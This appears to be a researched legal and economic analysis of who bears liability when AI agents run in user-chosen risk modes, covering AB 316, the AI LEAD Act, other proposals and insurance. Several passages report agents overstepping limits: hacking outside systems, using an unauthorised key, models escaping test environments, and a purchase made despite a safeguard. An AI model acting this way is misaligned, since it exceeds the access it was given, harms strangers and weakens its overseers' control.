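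Under AB 316, neither the developer nor the web designer in the florist's case could use the defence that the agent had picked the wrong address on its own initiative. The law does not decide who is liable, and it leaves their other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The developer could still argue that the web designer caused the harm by turning off the prompts, and the web designer could still argue that the developer had designed the agent poorly.

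The ban in AB 316 may also add less than it appears to. Courts already tend to treat software as a tool of whoever runs it, as in the Air Canada case. The ban also leaves defendants free to make a similar argument, that no reasonable person could have foreseen what the agent did. AB 316 will matter most if it stops juries from treating an AI system as a separate wrongdoer and assigning it a share of the fault, since nobody would pay that share of the damages.

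### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would address liability for risk settings that users choose more directly than any law now in force. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill, *S. 2937* (2025), on September 29, 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it breaks and injures their child.

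The bill would classify every AI system as a product and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm includes financial injury, so the florist could claim the $8,000, a loss that many American courts would not compensate and the EU directive does not cover.

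A "deployer" under the bill is anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others, so the web designer and the hosting company would both be deployers. They would be liable in the same way as the developer if they made a substantial modification to the system, or if they caused the harm by intentionally using it contrary to its intended use.

Section 102(b) provides that a use the developer intended is neither a modification nor misuse. The bill also limits substantial modifications to deliberate changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate and that alter the system's purpose, function or manner of use. A developer authorises a setting by offering it. If the web designer used the no-asking mode for its intended work, the developer would therefore remain liable under the bill for any defect in that mode.

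The definition would also keep developers liable for some changes that they never offered. For example, many developers could anticipate that impatient users would write scripts to approve every prompt. The manufacturer in *Robinson* won even though it knew about the holes in its safety gates, but under the AI LEAD Act, that kind of knowledge would count against a developer. Even if a developer did not foresee a modification, it would avoid strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

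Developers' one promising way to shift liability to users would be to define the intended use narrowly. Under the bill, a court infers the intended use from the target market and method of distribution only if the developer has not specified one. If a court treated Anthropic's advice to run bypass mode in isolated environments as defining the mode's intended use, someone who ran it on an ordinary laptop might be misusing it and could be liable as though they had developed it. A company could therefore promote a mode to everyone while reserving it for experts in the documentation.

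This strategy would not free the developer entirely, since the developer would remain strictly liable for a defect when the misuse was foreseeable. The user's misuse must also be intentional, but the bill doesn't specify whether the user must know that the use is forbidden or only intend to do what they did. The first, narrower reading would protect people who never saw the documentation, and it better fits the ordinary meaning of "misuse".

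A deployer could also ask the court to dismiss it from the lawsuit early. The court would have to agree if the developer was before the court and able to pay, unless the deployer had modified or misused the system. This would spare the web designer most of the cost of a federal case. The florist might still sue the designer for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The designer would probably argue that reviving a dismissed claim in another court creates such a conflict.

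The rule works much less well when the developer cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent the developer would have been. That is reasonable for a hosting company, which chose its supplier and can buy insurance. But the bill's definition of a deployer also includes a person using an agent at home. If the agent's developer went bankrupt, the web designer could owe the florist for a flaw the designer could not have discovered. The bill would let the designer reclaim the money from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little.

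Some of the drafting would cause trouble in court. When both sides are at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its conduct caused. This wording combines two conflicting rules, because limiting each side to its own portion is several liability, not joint and several liability. In the $1,000,000 example, if the user had intentionally misused the agent, the developer would have to pay either its own $300,000 share or the $900,000 that the user could not cover, depending on which rule the court applied.

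It is also unclear whether businesses could sue. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, but the bill lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers as possible plaintiffs. A florist trading under their own name could sue, but an incorporated flower shop or a company like PocketOS might have to ask an attorney general to sue.

A claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. The bill drops this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define this term. The exception may matter little in cases about settings, because a developer that offers a cautious mode has already shown that a safer design is feasible.

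Developers could not use their terms to undo these rules, because the bill makes unenforceable any term that waives a right, rules out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability. That would probably defeat a $100 cap on a claim for a lost business, and it appears to cover clauses that require users to go to private arbitration. But the bill does not mention indemnities, so a developer might still ask a business customer to reimburse it for a bystander's claim and argue that this shifts the cost without limiting anyone's liability.

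The Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would apply to past harm as long as the claimant sued after it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

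Its ideas have reappeared in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes very similar rules in the draft, including developer-style liability for deployers who modify or intentionally misuse a system. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions bills in Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI, proposals in other states to make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies with recognised risk-management practices. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would similarly shield developers from some claims when a licensed professional uses their product.

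### Three other proposals

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a more specific bill around October 1, 2026, in response to a run of incidents that year in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites. Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes both civil and criminal liability for hacking.

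A recklessness standard would make the user's choice of setting central to liability. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a user who merely accepted a default would rarely be liable. A user who had watched an agent probe other companies' servers and then switched off its approval prompts might be liable. The developer would have a similar defence if it had tested the mode and honestly believed that it was safe. The proposal is therefore more lenient to users and developers than ordinary negligence, unless the duty on developers is stricter than the word "reckless" implies. Stanciuc (2026) describes that duty in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* as one to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

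The florist might not benefit anyway. The web designer's agent overloaded the florist's server with traffic by mistake, without breaking into it, so the claim would depend on whether that counted as hacking. PocketOS's agent used a key that nobody had given it for the task, which would more naturally count.

Representative Lori Trahan would go further against developers. Targeted News Service carried her announcement on October 7, 2026, of a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties, such as the florist, to sue.

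Under such a rule, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had designed the menu or worded the warnings carefully. The user's choice could still matter if the final text included a misuse defence or reduced damages for careless claimants. Without such limits, strict liability would make a developer pay for harm caused by the fish farmer who connected a coding agent to the medicine pumps, and the developer would probably respond by removing the mode for everyone.

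The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, summarises a model bill for legislators to adopt in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Deployers and end users would be completely exempt from liability for such disasters. Contracts that made them reimburse the developer would be void, which would close the gap left by the AI LEAD Act.

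The model bill also goes further than AB 316 because it would stop a developer from arguing in its defense that its model had acted unexpectedly. A developer in California can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and toxic chemicals, for which American courts have long imposed strict liability. The analogy is imperfect because explosives are dangerous wherever someone sets them off, while an agent's danger depends heavily on what its user connects it to and which mode they choose. Courts also tend to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and AI is now very common. The institute's answer is the high threshold, since nobody downstream could absorb a loss of that size or test the underlying model.

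The threshold counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so a bad setting could in principle reach it through many small accidents. If a mode destroyed $10,000 of property for each of 100,000 people within a year, the total would be $1 billion. The florist would still need another basis for a claim, because lost orders are not property damage and one website is not critical infrastructure. The exemption for users is narrower than it appears. The model bill leaves existing claims in place, so victims of a catastrophe could still sue a careless user for negligence.

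### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration opposes new AI rules and says the threat of lawsuits will keep companies careful. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would protect the public better than making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On October 9, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the group did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

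A good argument for leaving the matter to judges is that they can distinguish a security team from a teenager and a drill press from a chatbot, while a statute has to fix its categories in advance. The AI LEAD Act treats a home user as a "deployer", which shows how easily a definition can cover the wrong person. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Ohm thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support claims over AI agents. Several Republican senators at the same hearing worried that regulation would help China catch up.

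The United States does not have the rule Bessent described. American law makes creators liable for defects and carelessness, but it often excuses them when a knowledgeable buyer refused a safeguard or a customer altered the product. In many states, if a user cannot pay their share of the damages, the victim bears that loss. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

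Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned of a gap that litigation would not fill: an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, a user might give an agent a harmless task in a mode that the developer tested with reasonable care, and the agent might break into a company's server to finish the job. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which neither the user nor the developer had. A negligence claim would fail because both were careful, and a product liability claim would fail unless the hacked company could prove a defect.

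Ohm agreed that the need to prove intent could limit the criminal law. Despite praising the common law, Ohm also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Those two views are compatible because judges can adapt the rules on carelessness and defects to new technology, but are much less likely to drop the requirement to prove one or the other. Dropping it means deciding who should bear the cost of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, and legislatures usually make that decision.

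### Who is liable under each text

The answers below assume that the user chose a setting the developer offered and used it for its intended purpose.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who is liable? | Would it cover the florist's lost orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Covers products marketed after December 8, 2026; many national laws were late | The developer, if the product was defective; the user only under national law | No |
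| EU AI Act | Adopted; the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | It does not decide compensation, but the user does not become a provider | No |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Whoever is liable under ordinary law; nobody can blame the AI's autonomy | It creates no new claim |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025 | The developer, if it was careless or the product was defective; the user if the developer cannot pay | Yes, if the florist sues as an individual |
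| Hawley–Murphy bill | Senate bill from October 2026 | The developer for reckless design, the user for reckless deployment | Only if the traffic counts as hacking |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft | The developer, even if it took reasonable care | Possibly, depending on the losses it covers |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal for legislators | The developer, but only for catastrophic harm | No |

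## What the liability rules would lead developers of adjustable agents to do

Liability rules affect what people do before an accident as well as who pays after it. A developer that expects to pay for damage done in a loose mode has a reason to make the mode safer, charge more for it or remove it, but may do none of these things if it expects its users to pay. A small numerical example shows how these incentives work and why making only one side pay can lead to bad results.

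### Accidents that two parties can prevent

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his model, the best rule minimises the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver can lower the risk of a crash by slowing down or by making fewer trips. Courts can judge the speed, but they rarely ask whether the trip was worth making. Shavell showed that when injurer and victim can both reduce the risk, no liability rule gives both of them the right incentives about how carefully to act and how much to do.

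The developer and the user of an AI agent are usually the two parties that can take precautions, but the victim may be a stranger. If the user bore the loss, the agent's price could reflect it, because an informed user would pay less for a dangerous agent. A stranger has no part in that bargain, so without liability neither the developer nor the user has a financial reason to consider the stranger's loss.

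### Two modes and a guard

Suppose an agent has an Ask mode, in which it requests approval for each command, and an Auto mode, in which it does not. The figures are invented, and this Auto is not Claude Code's auto mode. Auto saves the user $300 worth of time a year. The yearly chance that the agent causes a stranger a $50,000 loss is 0.1% in Ask and 1% in Auto, so the expected yearly harm is $50 in Ask and $500 in Auto.

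The Ask setting still carries some risk because people approve bad commands and software sometimes fails to ask. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs, despite a safeguard that was supposed to stop it from making such purchases without permission.

The developer can add a guard to Auto, such as a second AI model that reviews each command. The guard costs $60 a year per user and halves the risk.

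| Mode | Time saved | Cost of guard | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | $0 | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| Auto | $300 | $0 | $500 | −$200 |
| Auto with guard | $300 | $60 | $250 | −$10 |

The net values are negative only because they leave out the agent's basic usefulness, which is the same in every mode. Auto with the guard is the best choice. But for a user who saves only $100 a year in Auto, the guarded version is worth −$210, so that user is better off staying in Ask.

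### If only the user pays

Suppose the user alone must compensate the stranger, and users can't tell whether an agent has the guard. A developer would spend $60 per user to build the guard and couldn't charge more for it, so it leaves the guard out. An informed user with enough money to pay the compensation then picks Ask, which yields −$50 a year, over unguarded Auto, which yields −$200. Ask is safe, but $40 a year worse than guarded Auto.

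Other users make worse choices. Someone who thinks the risks are half their real size expects to pay $25 in Ask and $250 in Auto. Since Auto saves $300, it looks like a gain of $50. Someone who owns only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so their expected payments are $20 in Ask and $200 in Auto, and Auto looks like a gain of $100. Both users pick Auto without the guard, which is the worst of the three options. Shavell called the second user's situation the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has little effect on someone who can't pay it.

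All three users would want the guard if they could see that it worked, because by their own calculations it would save them $250, $125 and $100 respectively, all more than $60. Reliable evidence about an agent's safety could therefore correct much of the problem, even for users who underestimate the danger or can't pay for the harm.

### If only the developer pays

A developer that must pay the whole loss builds the guard, because the $60 guard prevents $250 in expected damages. The user now pays nothing for accidents, so anyone who saves time in Auto will choose it. The user who saves $100 costs the developer an extra $260, made up of $60 for the guard and $200 in additional damages.

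The developer can solve this by charging $260 more for Auto. A user who saves $300 by using Auto still buys it, but one who saves $100 does not. A smaller difference may be enough. If the developer offered a $150 discount for staying in Ask, the user who saves $100 would come out $50 ahead by accepting, and the developer would save $110.

| Who pays the stranger? | Does the developer build the guard? | User who saves $300 | User who saves $100 |
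|---|---|---|---|
| Informed user with enough money | No | Ask | Ask |
| User who halves the risks | No | Auto | Ask |
| User who can pay only $20,000 | No | Auto | Ask |
| Developer, same price for both modes | Yes | Auto | Auto |
| Developer, Auto costs $260 more | Yes | Auto | Ask |

Only the last row gives the best result for both kinds of user.

The surcharge still doesn't reward users for being careful within a mode. Suppose a user could spend $30 worth of time removing old passwords and addresses from project folders, which would halve the remaining risk in guarded Auto and prevent $125 in expected harm. A user who pays the same surcharge either way has no reason to do this unless careless users must bear part of the loss.

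### If both may pay

Suppose that in a state with several liability, jurors always assign the developer 30% of the blame, and users can pay their own share. The guard then saves the developer $75 (30% of $250), so it is still worth building. With a 20% share it would save only $50, and the developer would leave it out. The break-even share is 24%, so the 33% that jurors assigned to Tesla in *Benavides* would be enough to make the guard worth building in this example.

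Real jurors adjust each side's share of the blame to what that side did. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. If a developer expected to bear 50% of the blame without the guard and 20% with it, building the guard would cut its expected payments from $250 to $50.

A negligence rule can also lead the developer to build the guard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A developer that omitted the $60 guard would fail that test. But once it has built the guard, neither the developer nor a user who reasonably chose Auto has been careless, so the stranger bears the remaining $250 in expected losses. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter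 Ledyard, raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties.

Negligence also does little about users who gain only $100 from Auto. They may be careless by Hand's test, since the extra cost and danger exceed the value of the time they save, but a court has no practical way to measure that value. If the modes are priced differently, a court doesn't need to measure it, because each user decides whether Auto is worth the money.

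### What developers would probably change

A developer that bears most of the loss should take particular care over its default setting, because the default also applies to people who gain little from a loose mode. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late.

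Clatterbuck and colleagues question this view because it includes the losses people suffer but not the gains they miss. Liability has the same bias, because a user can sue over deleted files but is very unlikely to sue over hours wasted on approval prompts. Developers may therefore choose defaults that are too cautious, though the default with the most prompts isn't always the most cautious. If people approve nearly every prompt, as Anthropic's figures suggest, an automated check could be safer as well as quicker.

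The same developer would charge more for the loose mode or remove it. In the example, a developer that must charge one price saves $260 per user by removing Auto. Guarded Auto is $40 better than Ask when the user saves $300 and $160 worse when the user saves $100. Removing the mode therefore does more good than harm unless at least 80% of its users save $300. Charging separately for the mode would be better than removing it because those users could keep it.

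*Scarangella* gives developers a reason to check what a user knows before offering a loose mode, and joint and several liability gives them a reason to check whether the user can pay damages. They might require a short test, a verified business account or proof of insurance. These checks would shut out some competent hobbyists and require people to hand over personal information. Checking that the agent is running on an isolated machine would often be better, because it measures the danger more directly than the user's identity does.

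Developers would also keep better records, but perhaps of the wrong things. A log of who switched off the prompts, and after what warning, helps the developer shift blame to the user, while a log of how often the agent misread instructions may help the injured person. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore record users' clicks in detail and study its agent's mistakes as little as possible. The EU directive's disclosure rules reduce the benefit of hiding evidence of those mistakes, but they don't help if the developer never measured them.

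Publishing accident rates would do more for safety, because users would know which agents had an effective guard. Clatterbuck and colleagues take as a model American workplace pension plans, which must show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a suitable market index. For a menu of AI travel agents with different attitudes to risk, they suggest reporting the percentage of flights missed. A coding agent's developer could report how many sessions in each mode damaged something outside the user's project.

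Developers could respond more cheaply by adding prompts and disclaimers. Suppose an extra prompt costs the developer nothing and leads jurors to reduce the developer's share of the blame from 30% to 20%. The guard would then save the developer only $50, so it would no longer be worth $60. If users approve the prompt without reading it, the developer has replaced a guard that halves the risk with a prompt that doesn't reduce it.

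Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against trying to avoid liability by asking for approval at the last second. They discuss an Uber self-driving test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, investigators found, would probably have prevented the crash. The car alerted its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez was distracted by a phone, and prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The criminal case doesn't settle who should compensate the family, but it shows how a company can give a person formal control without enough time to use it.

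Developers who fear liability could also make their agents refuse more instructions. They might block whole categories of work, such as sending heavy traffic to any server whose ownership the user hasn't proved. That rule would have protected the florist with little inconvenience to the web designer. A ban on all traffic tests would also have protected the florist, but it would have left the designer unable to do the job.

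Liability also gives developers a reason to prefer limits that software enforces over instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling a human representative, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. The threat of damages can influence only the people who decide what the agent is able to do, not the agent itself.

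### Whether copying the user protects the developer

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that deferring to users may lessen developers' legal liability, but only if the agents match their users' attitudes so accurately that people come to treat them as genuine proxies. They also say that developers would remain morally responsible for tools that help people take harmful risks, and could suffer damage to their reputations.

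The condition is hard to meet. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Clatterbuck and colleagues found that people's choices between hypothetical gambles poorly predict what they do in practice. They favour asking people about their general willingness to take risks, which is more reliable but gives only a rough answer. A developer relying on that answer would struggle to prove that its agent had taken exactly the risk its user would have taken.

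A user's attitude to their own losses is also weak evidence of what they would do to other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone who hates being late and whose self-driving car goes 30 mph over the limit because it calculates that this gives the best chance of arriving on time. The car is deferring to a very cautious person, but it endangers everyone else on the road.

Deferring to the user's preferences should help the developer most when the user sues over their own loss, because jurors can weigh those preferences against the claim. Even then, a preference that software inferred from past behaviour is weaker evidence than a deliberate choice from a menu. If an agent takes more risks because its user has approved hundreds of prompts by reflex, the user may never have decided to accept more risk. The developer would then struggle to meet the three conditions in *Scarangella*.

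Against a stranger, the effect depends on the rule.

| Rule | Would deferring to the user reduce what the developer owes a stranger? |
|---|---|
| Several liability | Yes, if jurors assign more of the blame to the user |
| Joint and several liability | Only if the user can pay |
| *Scarangella* exception | Only if the user made an informed choice |
| EU product liability directive | No, if the agent was defective |
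| AI LEAD Act | Not for a defect in a use the developer intended |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Possibly, but copying reckless users without limits could itself be reckless design |
| CLAIM Act | Probably not |

The suggestion is therefore right about some American states, but those are also the states where deference can leave victims worst off if the user has no money. A developer seeking protection under the other rules would do better to offer a limited menu of tested options than to copy whatever the user seemed to want.

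Mukherjee and Chang describe an old version of this problem. In Roman law, a slave could do business with a fund that the slave's owner had set aside. The owner was fully liable for deals the owner had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other deals arising from it. An AI agent's user could similarly set aside money to cover the agent's mistakes. But if liability were limited to a $20,000 fund, every user would be in the position of the user who owns only $20,000, and Auto would again look cheaper than it is.

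### Evidence from other products

Research on physical products supports parts of this analysis. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a 1994 American law that ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. They found that planes became less likely to have accidents after the law protected their makers. Pilots and owners also seemed to take more care, which suggests they had been relying partly on the chance of compensation.

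This is good evidence that users respond to who bears the loss. It applies less well to the florist's case, because a careless pilot could die in the crash, whereas the web designer's carelessness mainly endangers somebody else's business. Ending the developer's liability would make the designer more careful only if the designer expected to pay instead. The study is also less informative about design, since the makers had built and sold these planes many years before the protection began.

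Liability can also drive suppliers out of a market. DuPont supplied a small amount of Teflon for jaw implants made by a company called Vitek. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for many permanent implants. In *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a large fall in patents for new implant technology. A company that sells access to an AI model for a few dollars could also stop selling it if the company faced unlimited claims over what other businesses built with the model.

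More moderate liability may have the opposite effect. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers did more product research as their liability costs rose, except at very high costs, where research fell. This suggests that a developer facing predictable claims would look for better safeguards before it abandoned a mode. None of these three studies is about software, which developers can change after selling it.

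### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance could make Auto's price reflect its danger even when the user has little money. Suppose the law required $50,000 of cover, and the insurer could see which mode the user chose and whether the guard was in use. It would charge about $50 for Ask, $500 for Auto and $250 for guarded Auto, before its own expenses. With the $60 for the guard included, guarded Auto would cost the user $260 more than Ask, the same difference that a liable developer would charge.

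This works because an insurer can spread many small risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but more would accept 100 such tosses, since they would probably come out ahead. An insurer with thousands of customers can reason the same way, provided their accidents are unrelated.

Accidents with AI agents may be related, because one faulty update can reach every customer on the same day. In late 2025, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

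Some insurers have begun to exclude these risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. AIG also asked regulators to approve exclusions, but said at the time that it had no plans to use them.

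The AI exclusions matter less than they seem to for damage by coding agents, because standard American general liability policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of tangible property. A business whose agent wiped a stranger's database might have had no cover even without the AI exclusions. It would need cyber or professional liability insurance, and would have to check those policies for AI exclusions too.

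Other companies now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. To illustrate, its chief executive described a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help someone whose agent was just as dangerous as the insurer had expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. This is closer to what is needed in the example, because an auditor can see a guard that a customer can't.

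Developers have difficulty buying enough insurance too. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was lower. One award as large as the $243 million in *Benavides* would use up most of the $300 million.

### What developers tell investors

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported in September that the AI developer Anthropic warned in its stock market listing prospectus of claims by customers and users over rogue agents. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic said that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for what autonomous agents do, and that the law had not settled when an agent's action binds the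 person who deployed it.

Anthropic doesn't appear to assume that its customers' choices will protect it from liability. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the public version of the filing from late October, warned of product liability, negligence and failure-to-warn claims, including claims over how customers use its technology. Anthropic also described it as an open question whether AI systems are products or services.

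Companies disclose risks broadly, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so investors should not read these warnings as forecasts. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The section covers risks from computing shortages to threats to humanity, so its length is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any particular lawsuit is.

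Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the predictions better than its warnings do. Almazora reports that Anthropic's product for financial advisers requires human approval for investment recommendations and client communications. Anthropic also recommends that these customers buy its Enterprise plan, which includes audit logs. Liability may not be the reason, since investment advisers have to keep records anyway.

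Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training after four of its models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems. This happened because an error had left an internet connection on. No customer had chosen a risk setting in those tests, and Anthropic may have acted for safety or reputation as much as for fear of lawsuits.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents. Regulators have not said clearly how they would treat users. Free Press Journal reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct agents. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

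### Autonomy, small developers and very large losses

If developers were liable for every loss, they would have a reason to overrule their users. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer should offer a financial assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets. An adult who understands the odds can fairly argue for being allowed to choose it. A rule could respect that choice by letting informed users accept risks to themselves while keeping the developer liable to strangers like the florist.

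Heavy liability may also favour large developers, which can pay for audits and an occasional judgment. Exempting small ones would be a poor solution. Suppose a developer with $1 million in assets has 10,000 users in Auto. It can expect about $5 million in claims a year without the guard and $2.5 million with it. Unless it has charged its users enough to cover those claims, it will go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by spending $600,000 on guards. It could also undercut a careful competitor that charges for the risk. Requiring insurance would prevent this, but only if small developers could buy it at a price their customers would pay.

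Haykel considers two alternatives to ordinary liability. One is immunity, which a legislature could offer developers in exchange for measures such as audits and public disclosures, as the RISE Act would in some professional settings. In the example, immunity would remove the developer's financial reason to build the guard, so the law would have to make the guard a condition of immunity. Legislators would need to know which guards work and update the requirements as agents changed.

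The other alternative is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. It could pay the florist quickly and cover losses that are too large, or too likely to happen together, for private insurers. But if every developer paid the same contribution, building the guard would not reduce what a developer paid. To keep the incentive to build it, the fund would have to charge more for modes that cause more accidents, which would require developers to report how often their agents do damage in each mode.
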